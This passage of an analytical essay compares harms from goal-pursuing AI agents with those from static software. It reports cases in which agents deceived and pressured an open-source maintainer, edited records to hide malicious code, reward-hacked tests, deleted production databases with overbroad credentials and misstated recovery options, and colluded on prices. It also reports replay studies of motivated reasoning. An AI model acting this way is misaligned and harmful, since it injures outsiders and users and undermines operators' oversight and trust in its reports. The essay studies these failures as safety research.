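The sister's position also differs from the landlord's because the agent gets its result by harming her. The office gains nothing from the landlord's loss, and the deduction would work just as well if the landlord never noticed it. The letter works only if the sister feels pressured. If she ignores it, the agent may well send her a more frightening one, and a more skilful agent would do her more harm.

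The office could try to build the sister's interests into the agent's aim. Writing to her beats the standard letter by $480, so a penalty of more than $480 for each letter to a relative would make the agent choose the standard letter again. But someone would have to think of relatives first, and if a letter to the claimant's employer would bring in $600 on average, the agent would write to the employer instead. Restricting the agent's access works better. If its mail tool accepts only the addresses of claimants with open cases, the agent can't write to the sister or the employer, whether or not anyone had thought of them.

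Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, give hypothetical examples of legitimate aims that lead to harm, but most of them are less clear-cut than this one. Their customer-retention agent, told to reduce cancellations, finds that making customers feel guilty works and escalates to harassing them. Those customers belong to the company using the agent, so a scoring system would have files on them too. Their price-monitoring agent does harm an outsider, by overwhelming another company's servers with requests, but this is a side effect of a misconfiguration, and a simple program stuck in a loop could cause the same harm.

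### Why better search finds more gaming

The sister's payment is also a case of specification gaming, since it raises the office's tally without serving the tally's purpose. The office counts recovered money because it wants people to return what they weren't entitled to. Most ordinary collection methods raise the tally by getting people to return that money. A few unusual plans raise the tally in other ways, and an agent that considers more plans is more likely to find one.

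The risk can grow quickly as an agent considers more plans. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a trick that beats every honest plan on the office's measure. An agent that considers ten plans at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a trick. With a thousand plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with five thousand it is over 99 per cent. So an instruction can seem safe for years with a weak agent and then fail with a stronger one, even though its wording is the same. This would help explain the abrupt increases in gaming that Chan and colleagues cite.

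Badly chosen measures cause problems in scoring systems too. A model trained to predict which cases will bring in money may rank people who pay without arguing above people who really owe. But that flaw stays the same after training ends, and an auditor can measure it. The model doesn't keep searching for new ways to bring in more money.

The arithmetic assumes that an agent will use any trick it finds. But a more capable model may also better understand what the office meant, and its developers can train it to decline to use such tricks. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often models use the tricks they find.

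ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks, tests this directly. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) points out that any pass must be a shortcut, because the benchmark's tests contradict the written instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the tasks when it had no way to report the problem, and on 9 per cent when it could flag a task for a person. Much of the cheating thus depended on a choice by whoever set up the task, which supports the continuity view's emphasis on operators. A benefits office that sets a recovery quota, and gives its agent no way to report that a debt can't be collected, risks the same behaviour. But GPT-5 still cheated on some tasks that it could have flagged instead.

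Bouke also criticises the benchmark for not recording flagged tasks as a separate outcome, so that its results group deliberate stops with honest failures. The omission is common. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, 87 measured out-of-scope effects or violations of the specification, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. Bouke's survey also mentions studies in which research agents attempted shortcuts more often over successive rounds of feedback, as one would expect if each round helps an agent learn what raises its score.

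Training by reward could strengthen the tendency, because a model that fools the program grading it can earn as much reward as it would for honest work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that this kind of gaming becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it is working to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misaligned behaviour. A fixed scoring formula isn't trained this way, so repeated use doesn't change how it calculates a score.

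### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an agent treated real people much as the imagined agent treats the sister. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of seven models by asking each agent to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

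The most serious run involved an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides which to accept. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also contacted other people directly and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

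The maintainer and the project's users had nothing to do with the test. The agent's plan involved the maintainer only because the project couldn't accept the code without approval. The users were at risk because they would have received the code if the maintainer had given in. AISI hadn't asked for any of this, and wrote that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task".

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, three days after the behaviour began. It found no evidence of harm, and in an October follow-up AISI (2026) stated that the incident had caused none, which would make it a near miss. AISI also said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

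Faults in the test made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave the public alone, because it hadn't thought the instruction necessary. But the configuration error can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

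### What the replays found

During the original run, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They went back to the moment just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary it was using to keep track of its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the internet.

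After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed with an explicit order not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions was clear in fewer of the five when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

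Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor reasoning. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants all the time. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. Their evidence is largely what models wrote about themselves, which they acknowledge is hard to verify. If they are right, it is risky to rely on an agent to check whether its plan would hurt an outsider, because the answer affects whether it can proceed.

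To find out how common such attacks are, the team then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts.

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
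| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models' reasons matter as much as their rates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did. Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability may also partly explain why rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. This fits the account of search above, in which a stronger agent finds more ways around obstacles.

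Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, so the trend is not inevitable. But they also recognised more often that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of its runs. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from spotting the test.

GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a report from before the model's release, had already found a higher rate than in earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI, however, found Astra less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. The two findings are compatible, since AISI looked at one kind of overreach and OpenAI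 at its alignment tests as a whole.

Rates also vary greatly with the scenario, so no single figure can be treated as a model's tendency to harm outsiders. In Anthropic's simulation of a different incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for those two newer models were at or below 1 per cent.

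### Incidents in which outsiders were affected

The AISI incident involved a new way to cause harm, but apparently no harm resulted. But in the same assessment, Anthropic describes four cases from its own cybersecurity testing in which Claude models got into the systems of real third parties. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

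Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Deleting the records harmed the company, if organisations can be harmed. But this is weak evidence for the novelty view, because the agent attacked the wrong target, and a fixed program with the wrong address could have deleted the same records.

The Mythos 5 case is stronger evidence. The model published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. Nobody had named any of the affected organisations as a target, even by mistake, but like the sister, they were useful for reaching the goal.

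Anthropic says that these incidents don't represent a new kind of misalignment, since it had already seen milder forms of the same recklessness in its earlier models. It is not comparing them with harms from static systems, though, and a static system surely could not have caused the same harm in the Mythos 5 case.

All of these cases come from tests, as does an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's alignment researchers also cite one case from ordinary use. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing the decision. This is a single case, but it put a real person's reputation at risk.

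### Organisations also search for means

Defenders of the continuity view can argue that institutions looked for harmful ways to reach their goals long before they had agents. Robodebt's officials wanted savings and chose methods to produce them. The letter to the sister also has precedents. Since 1977 US law has barred debt collectors from discussing a debt with most third parties, including the debtor's employer and most relatives, which suggests that the tactic was already known. On this view, an office and the fixed rule it applies already form a system that searches for means, and an agent moves part of that search into software.

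The reply is right that neither the tactic nor the victim has to be new, but it best explains harms that serve what an institution wants. Robodebt's officials knew what they were doing to recipients and carried on. Nobody at AISI wanted to deceive a maintainer, and AISI gained nothing from it. An account based on what institutions want can explain why an institution left the internet connection open, but not why the deception happened.

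A closer human parallel is the overzealous employee, such as a debt collector on commission who phones relatives against company policy. Organisations have always had this problem. Fixed-rule software removed some of it, because software that can only compare two numbers and send a standard letter cannot phone a debtor's relatives. Bovens and Zouridis observed that in the Dutch agencies, discretion moved to the people who designed the systems. An agent brings some discretion back to the point of contact with the public. Employees already caused the kind of harm that results, so it is new only in comparison with static systems, which is all the novelty view claims.

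### How much the test settings exaggerate

Another objection is that the incidents happened under artificial conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it says the public cannot buy the models in that configuration. The agents had also been told to break into something, unlike in typical office work. Anthropic considers this kind of behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and reports that the filters on its general-release model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

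Bouke's audit also found that the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect to occur in 20 of the 22 incidents it covers. One of the studies that Bouke reviews varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints and the opportunity to cause harm across 1,800 runs. Goal pressure alone did not produce out-of-scope effects. They appeared only when weakened constraints coincided with an opportunity, and they stopped once the researchers restored the constraints.

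Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further case as serious as the four it had disclosed. That suggests such incidents are rare, though most of those runs may have had no access to the outside world. The records come mostly from testing and training, so they are weak evidence of how often agents used in offices and homes harm outsiders.

The objection therefore holds against reading the 60 per cent figure as a forecast for everyday use, but it is weaker against the claim about how the harm arises. Switching off a filter makes it easier for an attempt to succeed, but it doesn't give the agent the idea of deceiving a maintainer. Bouke separates an agent's inclination to try something out of scope from the likelihood that its surroundings will let it succeed, while noting that the inclination also depends on what the surroundings offer. Safeguards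 mainly reduce the likelihood of success, so the agent may still be looking for a way through.

### The part of the novelty view that survives

In AISI's test, the agent wrote to a maintainer. A static security scanner, which runs a fixed list of checks on a fixed list of machines, would never have done that, however fast it ran, and neither would AISI. The agent therefore took a harmful step that neither its operator nor the operator's static software would have taken. The agent in Anthropic's Mythos 5 case also took such a step, and it did get into outside organisations' systems.

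A system that chooses its own means can therefore harm people in a new way. It can injure them because they are useful to its plan, even if the operator never scored, listed or thought about them. This requires both goal-directedness and underspecification. The sister would not get her letter if the agent didn't select steps by their results, or if the office dictated every step.

The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that pursuing a goal makes such harm unavoidable. Giving GPT-5 an honest alternative reduced its cheating by more than four fifths, and an explicit order stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays. An agent that can write only to claimants can't write to their relatives, however well it plans. No one has shown that harm to outsiders is common in everyday use.

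Even so, the usual check on a scoring system would miss the problem. An auditor who tested the debt-recovery agent on a sample of claimants' files could find every miscalculated debt without learning that the sister had paid one. To discover her payment, the auditor would have to trace what the agent did and whom it contacted.

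## Pricing software with and without learning

Robodebt and the July 2026 incident differ too much for a comparison to isolate what pursuing a goal adds to the harm. Pricing software allows a closer comparison, because static software and software that pursues profit can both keep prices above competitive levels, and the buyer loses the same money either way.

### Rent recommendations from pooled data

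RealPage sells software that recommends rents to owners and managers of apartment buildings. Like Robodebt, the software is a static system.

According to the US Justice Department, competing landlords shared private data with RealPage, which trained its models on current leases and also used competitors' data to recommend a rent for each apartment. Suppose a landlord is considering cutting the rent on an empty apartment from $1,500 to $1,400. Without the software, the landlord sees only the rents that nearby buildings advertise, and may cut the price for fear of losing tenants to them. A recommendation based on what tenants in those buildings actually pay could show that the cut is unnecessary. If the other landlords get similar advice, none of them has much reason to cut.

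The department also alleged that some features of the software limited price decreases and aligned rivals' prices, and that competing property managers exchanged sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and in November 2025 proposed a settlement that did not require the company to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). Greystar, a landlord that manages more than 820,000 units, had already reached its own deal with the government, which a judge later approved (Courthouse News). Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and a federal court approved settlements of those claims in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some states are still pursuing their own case and disagree with RealPage over whether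 the federal deal ended it (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

The federal case against RealPage and the renters' claims both ended in settlements, so neither produced a court finding on how much the software raised rents. The parties agreed on the $360 million to end the lawsuits, so that amount doesn't measure the effect on rents either.

The proposed federal remedy would mainly restrict the data RealPage's software can use. The software could no longer use competitors' private data to set rents, and RealPage could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. The models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor.

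### How two programs learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that programs can reach high prices without any shared data. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action seems in each situation and updates it with experience.

In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. A program sets each seller's price, and its reward is that seller's profit for the period. In every period, both programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, and a demand formula divides the customers between the sellers. If both sellers cared only about the current period, they would each charge about 1.47, the competitive price, because neither could then earn more by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both sellers would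 charge about 1.92.

Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and with 15 prices to choose from in each, the table has 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total future profit from charging price p in situation s. After each period the program updates the one entry it has just used:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

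Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate α determines how far the program moves the old entry, and δ determines how much weight the program gives to the future. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest entry for the new situation is 6.00, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.70), or 5.15.

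At first the programs choose prices at random. Over time they experiment less and pick the price with the highest entry more often. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs, each until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The programs had no instruction to collude, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market.

To measure the outcome, the researchers calculated how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

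Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 per cent means full competition and 100 per cent means a perfect monopoly. The average was 85 per cent in the main case and stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning settings.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78, and a cut to 1.58 raised the seller's profit by about 10 per cent for that period. In the next period both charged about 1.55, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. Counting the later losses, the cut left the seller about 3 per cent worse off. Across the experiment, such cuts failed to pay in more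 than 95 per cent of cases. Economists call the rival's response a punishment because it makes undercutting unprofitable.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future profit counted for much less, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Programs with no memory, which can't respond to a rival's price cut, also priced close to the competitive level. These experiments are close to a laboratory version of the working test, because the market stayed the same and most of the harm disappeared when the programs stopped planning ahead.

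The pricing example also shows that goal-directedness can cause harm without underspecification. The letter to the claimant's sister required an agent with a wide choice of methods. These programs can only choose one of 15 prices, so high prices must come from pursuing profit over time in a market where the rival does the same. Neither program could keep prices high by itself, because if one seller always charged the competitive price, the other would earn most by charging about the same. The harm comes from how the two programs adapt to each other, and replacing either with a fixed competitive price would remove it.

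### Petrol stations in Germany

The closest thing to evidence of realized harm, which simulations can't provide, comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they searched each station's price history for abrupt changes in behaviour. About 30 per cent of stations changed in several respects within a four-week span, mostly in the middle of 2017, and the researchers treated these as adopters. Because stations may adopt software when their local market is already changing, the study used whether a brand's headquarters appeared to have adopted it to separate the software's effect from the reasons for adopting it.

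Among stations that adopted the software, margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) rose only at those with local competitors. In a 2020 version of their study, Assad and colleagues found that places with exactly two stations had no change in margins when one station adopted the software and a 28 per cent rise when both did.

Learned collusion would produce this pattern. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors and stations whose competitors hadn't adopted it should have gained too. But the study infers adoption from prices and can't show how the software chose them. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, also raise the possibility that a shared supplier acts as a hub through which its customers coordinate. In that case, the stations would be more like the landlords who used RealPage than like Calvano and colleagues' programs.

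### The objection about training time

Sceptics mainly object that this kind of learning takes too long to matter. At a medium setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. If sellers changed prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and no business would tolerate a program that charged random prices for much of that time.

Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before learning ends, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation, which takes seconds. They tested how well such training carries over by giving each trained program a new partner. The profit gain at first dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, so most of what a program had learned was useful only with its old partner. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, with profits almost as high as before.

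The objection is stronger against learning programs in general. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in every combination. The products were identical, and the cheaper seller won every customer. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of more than 77 per cent with identical products, so the result depends heavily on the learning method. Most of the methods in the newer study don't account for how today's price will affect what the rival does later.

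Language models avoid the delay because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 into essentially the same simulated market. They told each agent in plain language to maximise long-run profit. Each period, the agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, read its notes from the previous period, and set a new price. They didn't tell the agent the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods.

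In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43 per cent of the way from competition to monopoly. That is roughly half of what the Q-learning programs achieved, but it took a tiny fraction of the time. A seller that changed prices every five minutes would complete 300 periods in about a day.

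So the objection about training time doesn't hold for language-model agents, at least in simulations. Firms have also begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention tools at Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, but don't suggest that any of them has led to collusion.

### How a sentence in the instructions changes the price

Fish and colleagues also compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should focus on profit, and the other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more of the product. Both led to high prices, but prices were higher with the profit version, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. In a separate test, agents with either version always answered that lower prices usually sell more, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap. A seller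 could therefore overcharge customers by using an instruction that doesn't seem legally objectionable.

One reason may be concern about price wars, which agents with the profit version mentioned more often in their notes. To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor. The effect is small, so concern about price wars can explain only part of the behaviour.

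Later work has reproduced the basic finding and shown that the outcome changes easily with the conditions. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents competing over quantities divided the products between them, leaving buyers with fewer sellers to choose from. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found the same effect of wording, though weaker, in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the outcome depended on how patient the agents were and how much data they had, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not prevent high prices.

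Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm connects the model to the market can matter as much as the model. Agents that set one price each period, using a full record of their own and their rival's prices, kept prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that chose a range of prices every 25 periods, using summaries of past results, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

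### Where the match is imperfect

Besides the pursuit of profit, the two kinds of software differ in their settings. RealPage's software recommended rents to dozens of landlords for real homes, whereas most of the experiments involve two sellers who let software set their prices entirely. Collusion is generally harder with more sellers. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four, which is still substantial. The gain also fell below 60 per cent when an extra seller entered and left the market at random.

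The evidence also differs in quality. The case against RealPage rests on allegations about real conduct that were never tested at trial. The experiments are carefully controlled but involve no real purchases. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that most evidence on collusion and similar market behaviour comes from simulations and that few studies observe agents trading with each other in a live market.

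According to the Justice Department, RealPage designed some features to limit price cuts, whereas nobody designed the language-model agents to do so. The experiments involved no shared private data, but both sellers often used the same model. Shops may likewise rent their pricing agents from one company, and so share a supplier as RealPage's landlords did, even if they never exchange information.

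### An old harm that the usual remedy may miss

Sellers have long colluded to keep prices high. When they do so without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and Calvano and colleagues say it has been lenient towards tacit collusion partly because experts thought people rarely managed it. In early laboratory studies, human sellers often managed it in pairs but almost never in groups of four or more, although later studies have found more exceptions.

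The continuity view is therefore right about the harm. A tenant who pays $50 too much loses the same amount whether landlords pooled their data or two agents learned not to undercut each other. The two cases differ in what an authority can do about them.

Most of the terms imposed on RealPage would have no effect on Fish and colleagues' agents, which used no private data from competitors, attended no meetings and had no built-in limit on price cuts. Two shops using such agents could comply with the ban on shared data and still charge customers close to the monopoly price. Their owners might not know this was happening. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

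The US Justice Department expects firms to understand their pricing technology. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior official there, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But an owner who studied one agent carefully might find only a program that seeks profit and responds sensibly to competitors, which is legal. The problem appears when someone examines both sellers together, and competing firms can't easily inspect each other's software. Trying to do so might create a new problem, because they would be sharing sensitive information.

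Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority could demand the firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry. It could then force one program to cut its price and see whether the rival responds with a temporary price war, an experiment that no one can run on human managers. Reading the agents' reasoning is less reliable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

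Changing the agents may also help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that telling agents to avoid tacit collusion lowered prices, although *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* found that changing their incentives or adding a new competitor worked better. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that firms could also limit what agents see and how often they reset prices. These remedies are practical, but an authority first has to suspect collusion in a market where nobody has made an agreement.

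## Acting without a person in between

The programs in the pricing experiments could only set prices, and each price took effect without anyone approving it. Robodebt's debt notices and MiDAS's fraud findings went out in much the same way. The operator of a system that automatically issues one kind of decision knows in advance what it can do, though not how often it will do it wrongly. People say such systems have "no human in the loop", and they also say this of agents that can send emails, edit files and delete databases. But an operator may not know in advance what an agent can do if it chooses among many kinds of action and has credentials broad enough to carry them all out.

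If the benefits office connected its flagging software to the payment system, the software could deduct money from the wrong claimants but do nothing else. An agent with an administrator's login could make the same deductions, and it could also email every claimant or erase the claims database.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

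The fault was in an order router. The router could split a customer's order for 1,000 shares into smaller orders and send them to different trading venues, stopping once it had bought all 1,000. Its servers still held Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could not detect that an order was complete, but nobody noticed because the feature was not in use.

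In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers and missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

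In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

Knight's staff were at work throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that unwanted shares were piling up. The screen didn't show how much each account could hold and couldn't stop the orders, and no software enforced the $2 million limit on the account holding the shares. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were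 working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

The router had no aim and could only place orders, but its directness of impact was enough to nearly destroy a company. The working test is hard to apply here because no staff could approve 1,500 trades a second. But the cause was an ordinary installation error, which the SEC thought a simple double-check could have caught. According to the SEC, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", which is the kind of amplification the continuity view would predict.

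### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. Replit's platform lets people create software by describing it in plain language. According to a description quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end, the part users see, for a database of business contacts.

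At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports. An agent that could change test data could therefore change live data. SaaStr admits in its account of the incident that it had never imagined testing and the live app would share a database.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live data, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data. He still lost about 100 hours of work, by heise online's count, and Replit was to compensate him for it.

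SaaStr describes the false statement about recovery as part of an attempt to hide the deletion. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent had no information about the restore function. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true. The commands the agent ran and the access it had are therefore better evidence than its own account.

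Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent but the agent cannot change anything.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its main database was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, which catalogues public reports of harm involving AI. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which blames both the coding tool and the hosting company.

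The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found that some login credentials didn't match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave full access to PocketOS's Railway account. With a single request that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored alongside it. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

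The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovered data was apparently complete and quotes a 27 April post in which Crane confirmed the recovery.

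Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane says every Railway token had unlimited powers, and customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's side, as Abdelwahab gives it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Either way, PocketOS didn't know how much power the token gave.

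They agree that deletions were harder to undo through Railway's interface for software than on its website. A customer who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request from software took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software.

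### What broad permissions add

Knight's losses built up over millions of trades. For software that repeats one kind of action, the total loss is roughly

L = r × t × c

where r is the number of actions per second, t is the number of seconds before someone stops it, and c is the average loss per action. At Knight, r was about 1,480, t was 2,700 and c was about $115. An operator can limit each of these separately, for instance with a cap on orders per second or an automatic cut-off. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million.

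For an agent with broad credentials, c depends on which action the agent chooses, and one bad choice can do so much harm that t hardly matters. The PocketOS agent made its deletion with a single request, and someone watching the screen would have had nine seconds to understand it and respond. The only things that would have helped were a safeguard before the deletion, such as a required approval or a token with narrower permissions, or a way to undo it afterwards.

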